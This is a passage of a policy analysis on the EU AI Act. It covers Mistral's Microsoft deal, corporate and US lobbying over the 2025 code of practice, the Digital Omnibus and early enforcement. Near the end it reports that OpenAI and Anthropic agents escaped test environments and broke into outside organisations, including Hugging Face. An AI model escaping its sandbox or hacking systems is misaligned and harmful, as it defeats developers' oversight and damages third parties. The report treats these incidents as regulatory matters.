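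In June, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the talks with Mistral took "some months of work". Bertuzzi concluded that Mistral had negotiated with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the law, and that this could revive the suspicion that it had served as Microsoft's Trojan horse.

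The overlap depends on what Smith meant by "some months". Four months before the announcement was late October 2023, before the three governments turned against rules for models. Three months before was late November, when their paper was already circulating. Two months before was after the December deal.

If the longer period is right, Mistral was asking governments to protect it as an alternative to American companies while arranging to sell through one of them, and officials had good reason to want to know that. But this would not show that Microsoft shaped the lobbying. Mistral had its own motive for wanting lighter rules, and O had been campaigning for them since June. The two companies were also asking for different things that autumn, since only Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models. A message in which they coordinated, or a change in Mistral's position once the talks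 began, would be evidence of a Trojan horse, but nobody has published either.

Microsoft's €15 million investment was also small. It would buy less than 1% of Mistral at the company's valuation at the time, which Jacobin's *Why Is Europe So Far Behind Silicon Valley?* gives as €2 billion. Gemmell (2024) reported in *Microsoft partnership with France’s Mistral AI won’t face British antitrust probe* that Britain's competition authority closed its inquiry in May 2024 because Microsoft had not acquired the ability to "materially influence" Mistral's commercial policy. The European Commission said it would analyse the agreement, but a competition lawyer explained in ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* that EU merger rules apply only where one company gains "decisive influence" over another. Both legal tests concern control of a company, so they do not settle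 whether Mistral had been candid with the governments that defended it.

Von Thun gave Jacobin a better explanation. He said the concentration of the technology sector lets the big companies "co-opt or neutralize" anyone in AI who might challenge them. If he is right, a start-up in Mistral's position would need a partner like Microsoft even if it sincerely wanted to be independent. The deal would then reflect the state of the market, and would be rather weak evidence that Mistral's earlier argument was a farce.

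### Mistral in 2026

Microsoft has not neutralised Mistral so far. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and became Mistral's largest shareholder, according to Sacra. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, about ten times its valuation at the time of the Microsoft deal. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung led the round and that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among the other participants, but not Microsoft.

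This record weakens both sides' arguments. Mistral grew tenfold while the AI Act was taking effect, so binding rules for models did not put it out of business, though it might have grown faster without them. It also grew before the DMA affected any cloud provider, although von Thun suggests in the Project Syndicate essay that a strong European industry requires determined enforcement. But Mistral is only one company, and Aleph Alpha, which faced the same upcoming law and the same rivals, had "effectively" given up by the time he wrote.

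It is less clear whether a bigger Mistral makes Europe less dependent. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, without taking a new stake. The Next Web's *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* describes this as Microsoft bankrolling its partner. But according to the companies' joint statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*, Microsoft will gain access to Mistral's processors for its own services, which makes it a customer. Mistral is in a stronger position than in 2024, when it needed Azure to reach buyers, although Microsoft's spending also gives it influence over Mistral.

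The month before, the US government had paused foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that this made technological independence more urgent in Europe. A European company that runs Mistral's open models in its own data centre does not risk losing access in that way. Mistral still has to buy its chips from Nvidia, though, and it wants a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030.

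## Company and US government pressure on the 2025 code of practice

Von Thun expected the fight over foundation models to resume once the EU began to implement the AI Act, and in 2025 it resumed over the code of practice. He has said little about the code itself. His comments are about pressure on EU technology law in general, and the evidence about the code comes from other people.

Von Thun's piece closest in time is *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025), which he wrote with Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. Social Europe published it on 22 April 2025, while the code was still in draft, but the article never mentions the code. Fortune (2025) reports that Schaake was one of the experts drafting it, which may be why.

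Von Thun and Schaake write that the EU's "fixation on deregulation" leaves its policymaking "increasingly vulnerable to lobbying by powerful corporate interests". They expect the Commission's decision to shelve draft AI and privacy rules to help the technology giants more than start-ups. They accuse the Trump administration of "brazen attacks on EU tech regulation" and warn that whoever controls Europe's cloud services could make access to them depend on light rules for American firms. They want the EU to implement the AI Act because it protects people from dangerous AI systems.

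His other statements are broader still. In February 2025 he told The Nation (2025) that there were "a lot of conflicting reports" about how the Commission would deal with the alignment between Silicon Valley and Donald Trump, so he was not yet claiming that it had given way. In *Doubling Down, not Backing Down*, von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev call big technology companies political actors that threaten European sovereignty, and ask for tougher enforcement. In his essay for the book *Musk, Power, and the EU*, as summarised in the Open Markets Institute's *Europe vs. the Tech Plutocrats*, von Thun urges the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows trade retaliation against countries that put economic pressure on it. He accuses the Trump administration of seeking to "sabotage" European digital regulation in *Europe’s Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow*.

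### How the experts wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission put thirteen independent experts, including Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, in charge of the drafting. About 1,000 participants sent them comments or attended plenary sessions and workshops (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission then missed its 2 May deadline, saying participants had asked for more time to comment. It published the final text on 10 July 2025 (the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*), 23 days before providers' legal duties began to apply.

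The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, the requirements depend on the provider's tier, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Providers who sign that chapter promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept from a model, and to report to the AI Office on how they assessed that risk. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas the Act requires only that they report "without undue delay".

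The journalist Luca Bertuzzi said in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators* that the voluntary code would set the benchmark for complying with the law. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati write in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a provider must do a lot of work to show that another method is equally effective.

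### What happened to fundamental rights

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. In the second draft, the experts put large-scale illegal discrimination on the list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to assess. In the third draft, they moved it to an appendix of additional risks that providers could consider, along with risks to democracy. Four risks stayed on the compulsory list: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

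Suppose again that a powerful model tends to mark down CVs from women. The second draft would have required its developer to assess whether the model discriminated on a large scale, while the third would have made this assessment optional. DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from the newspaper De Volkskrant, that the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT and Copilot would no longer have to test them for discriminatory or racist content.

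Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), they objected that the third draft also made it voluntary to deal with child sexual abuse material and with intimate images shared without consent.

MEPs also protested to Virkkunen in March. Van Sparrentak, who had criticised the Microsoft deal a year earlier, said, "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary," and objected to a "complex maze" of criteria that narrowed the duty further. A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would not take a position until it had the final draft.

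The MEPs were probably right that a code could not leave all risks to fundamental rights to the provider's discretion. The Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so lawmakers must have thought that some of those risks would qualify. The third draft still has a legal argument in its favour. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models, and a small language model can also mark down women's CVs, so discrimination may not qualify.

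In the final text, the experts partly reversed this change. A signatory must consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of each type. If it does, the signatory must assess and reduce that risk. But only the four risks on the compulsory list automatically count as systemic. The developer of the biased model must now consider discrimination, although it may still conclude that the problem is not systemic.

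Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the final code secured provisions on rights, but that providers had won "important concessions".

### What the companies asked for and got

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the code's drafting, on 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. Drawing on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, they conclude that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and successfully lobbied for a much weaker code.

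Their main evidence is that the companies that make the models, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Other participants had far fewer chances to speak, and in the large online sessions they could do little more than vote for each other's questions. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati also complained that US companies had privileged access.

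Defenders of the process reply that model providers made up only about 5% of the participants, or roughly 50 out of 1,000. This does not answer a complaint about access, because 50 companies that meet with the drafters can easily have more influence than 950 participants who vote on questions. The drafters had a good reason to meet providers separately, since few outsiders know how these companies test their models, but they could have held comparable workshops for the other participants.

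The companies could also threaten not to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would stay out unless the code changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An unsigned code would have embarrassed the Commission, but the threat was limited because a company that stayed out would still have had to comply with the Act.

Industry saw the process differently. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as led by "members of civil society" and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), European digital trade associations asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" code. A post on DisCo, a blog run by the trade association CCIA, said the code should serve EU leaders' aim of reducing the burden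 on business.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers had a more precise objection, which makes it possible to check what the companies got. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Ebers argues that a code may explain the Act's duties but may not add to them, and lists requirements in the third draft that have no basis in the law. He leaves open whether the requirements are reasonable. Three of them can be compared with the final text:

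| Requirement in the third draft | Final code |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk before release | Remains, with exceptions |
| Providers check whether crawlers that collected protected content obeyed websites' opt-outs | Gone |
| Providers reduce the risk that products built on the model reproduce protected works | Remains |

The companies therefore got rid of one of the three, the requirement that a provider investigate how somebody else collected a dataset. EPRS (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists five copyright measures in the final code, including a duty to respect opt-outs when the provider itself crawls the web.

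The requirement for outside evaluators is the strongest evidence against the view that the companies wrote the code. Parliament wanted independent experts in 2023, Microsoft lobbied against them, and the adopted law left them out. The code's drafters restored the requirement for companies that sign, with some exceptions. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Those exceptions may turn out to be generous, but the Act itself requires no outside evaluation.

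Ebers's criticism of the procedure is harder to dismiss. Drafters without legal training were writing rules that would influence enforcement, with no set procedure and little involvement from Parliament or member states. He overestimated the code's legal effect, because he expected approval to create a presumption of compliance, which it does not. But the lack of a set procedure may also explain how the companies got their own workshops, since no rule guaranteed the other participants equal treatment.

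### What the US government asked for

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* calls the letter a démarche, a formal diplomatic message, and reports that Washington asked the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act or at least fix the flaws it saw.

This went further than most of the companies' requests to the drafters. The companies wanted a code they could sign, while the US government's first choice was to halt the law behind the code. In May an EU official told Kroet that US companies had not changed their attitude to the code since Trump took office and were still engaging with it.

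The dates also make it unlikely that the letter weakened the provisions on fundamental rights. The experts had made those risks optional in March, a month before the letter, and partly reversed the change after it arrived. US pressure could have had an earlier effect, since Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris in February, but nobody has shown that it led the drafters to change the text. The duties for models began to apply on schedule, without the pause the US government had sought.

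The US government kept objecting even after companies began to sign. At the end of July, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, said it was "unfortunate" that the EU was forcing American companies to sign in order to reach its market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). His remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had got the code they wanted, although he had his own reasons to present them as victims.

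### Who signed

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

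Google writes in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first, though the company still fears slower development and deployment. This partly supports Corporate Europe Observatory's position, because a large company is acknowledging that the text moved in its direction. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the text did not move far enough for every company.

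Flores Moleón's warning about regulatory capture applies more to how the code was drafted than to the final text. The companies had more access than other participants and won concessions on data and, for a time, on fundamental rights. They did not get rid of outside evaluation, and critics of the third draft won back part of what they had lost.

### The Digital Omnibus

Companies had also been pressing the Commission to delay the Act. The Commission refused in July 2025, IAPP reported. Four months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. Parliament adopted the change in June 2026.

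The partial pause gave the US government some of what it had asked for. But European companies had also wanted a delay, and Commission officials were already committed to simplification, so it is unclear from the outcome whose pressure had an effect.

Von Thun and Schaake predicted in April 2025 that the coming simplification would help the technology giants more than start-ups. The AI part of the Omnibus gives that prediction little support. It kept the duties on general-purpose models, which apply to OpenAI, Google and their competitors, and delayed the duties on high-risk systems, which apply to a much wider group of firms. The developer of a powerful language model must already manage its systemic risks, while a small company selling a CV-sorting tool built on that model has until December 2027 to comply. The technology giants also sell high-risk systems and will benefit from the same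 delay.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same reasons to lobby again before the new dates.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, news had broken that an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

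On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office was very cooperative before August but now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

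In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act generally exempts testing before release, so a company could argue that its duties had not yet begun when the break-in happened. That would leave a serious gap, because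 loss of control is one of the four risks that the code's drafters always treated as systemic.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to go beyond questions and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories worry that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

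Von Thun's main criticism of enforcement in 2026 concerns laws other than the AI Act. *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty* cites media reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stopped a billion-euro fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act to avoid American retaliation. He says the EU has also delayed or weakened enforcement of the Digital Services Act and competition law since Trump returned to office. He thinks the EU got almost nothing in return, because Trump has already partly backed away from a trade deal that was one-sided to begin with.

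The same may be happening with the AI Act, but the evidence is thinner. In October Uuk summarised a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that von der Leyen and her commissioners were weighing the geopolitical drawbacks of further regulation. The newspaper also blamed tight budgets and too few staff, with only about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Voss, the German MEP who rejected the three-country paper in 2023, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and said the Commission worked too slowly to keep up with the technology. A small office with a slow procedure and an unclear mandate would probably have struggled with the Hugging Face case even without pressure from Washington.
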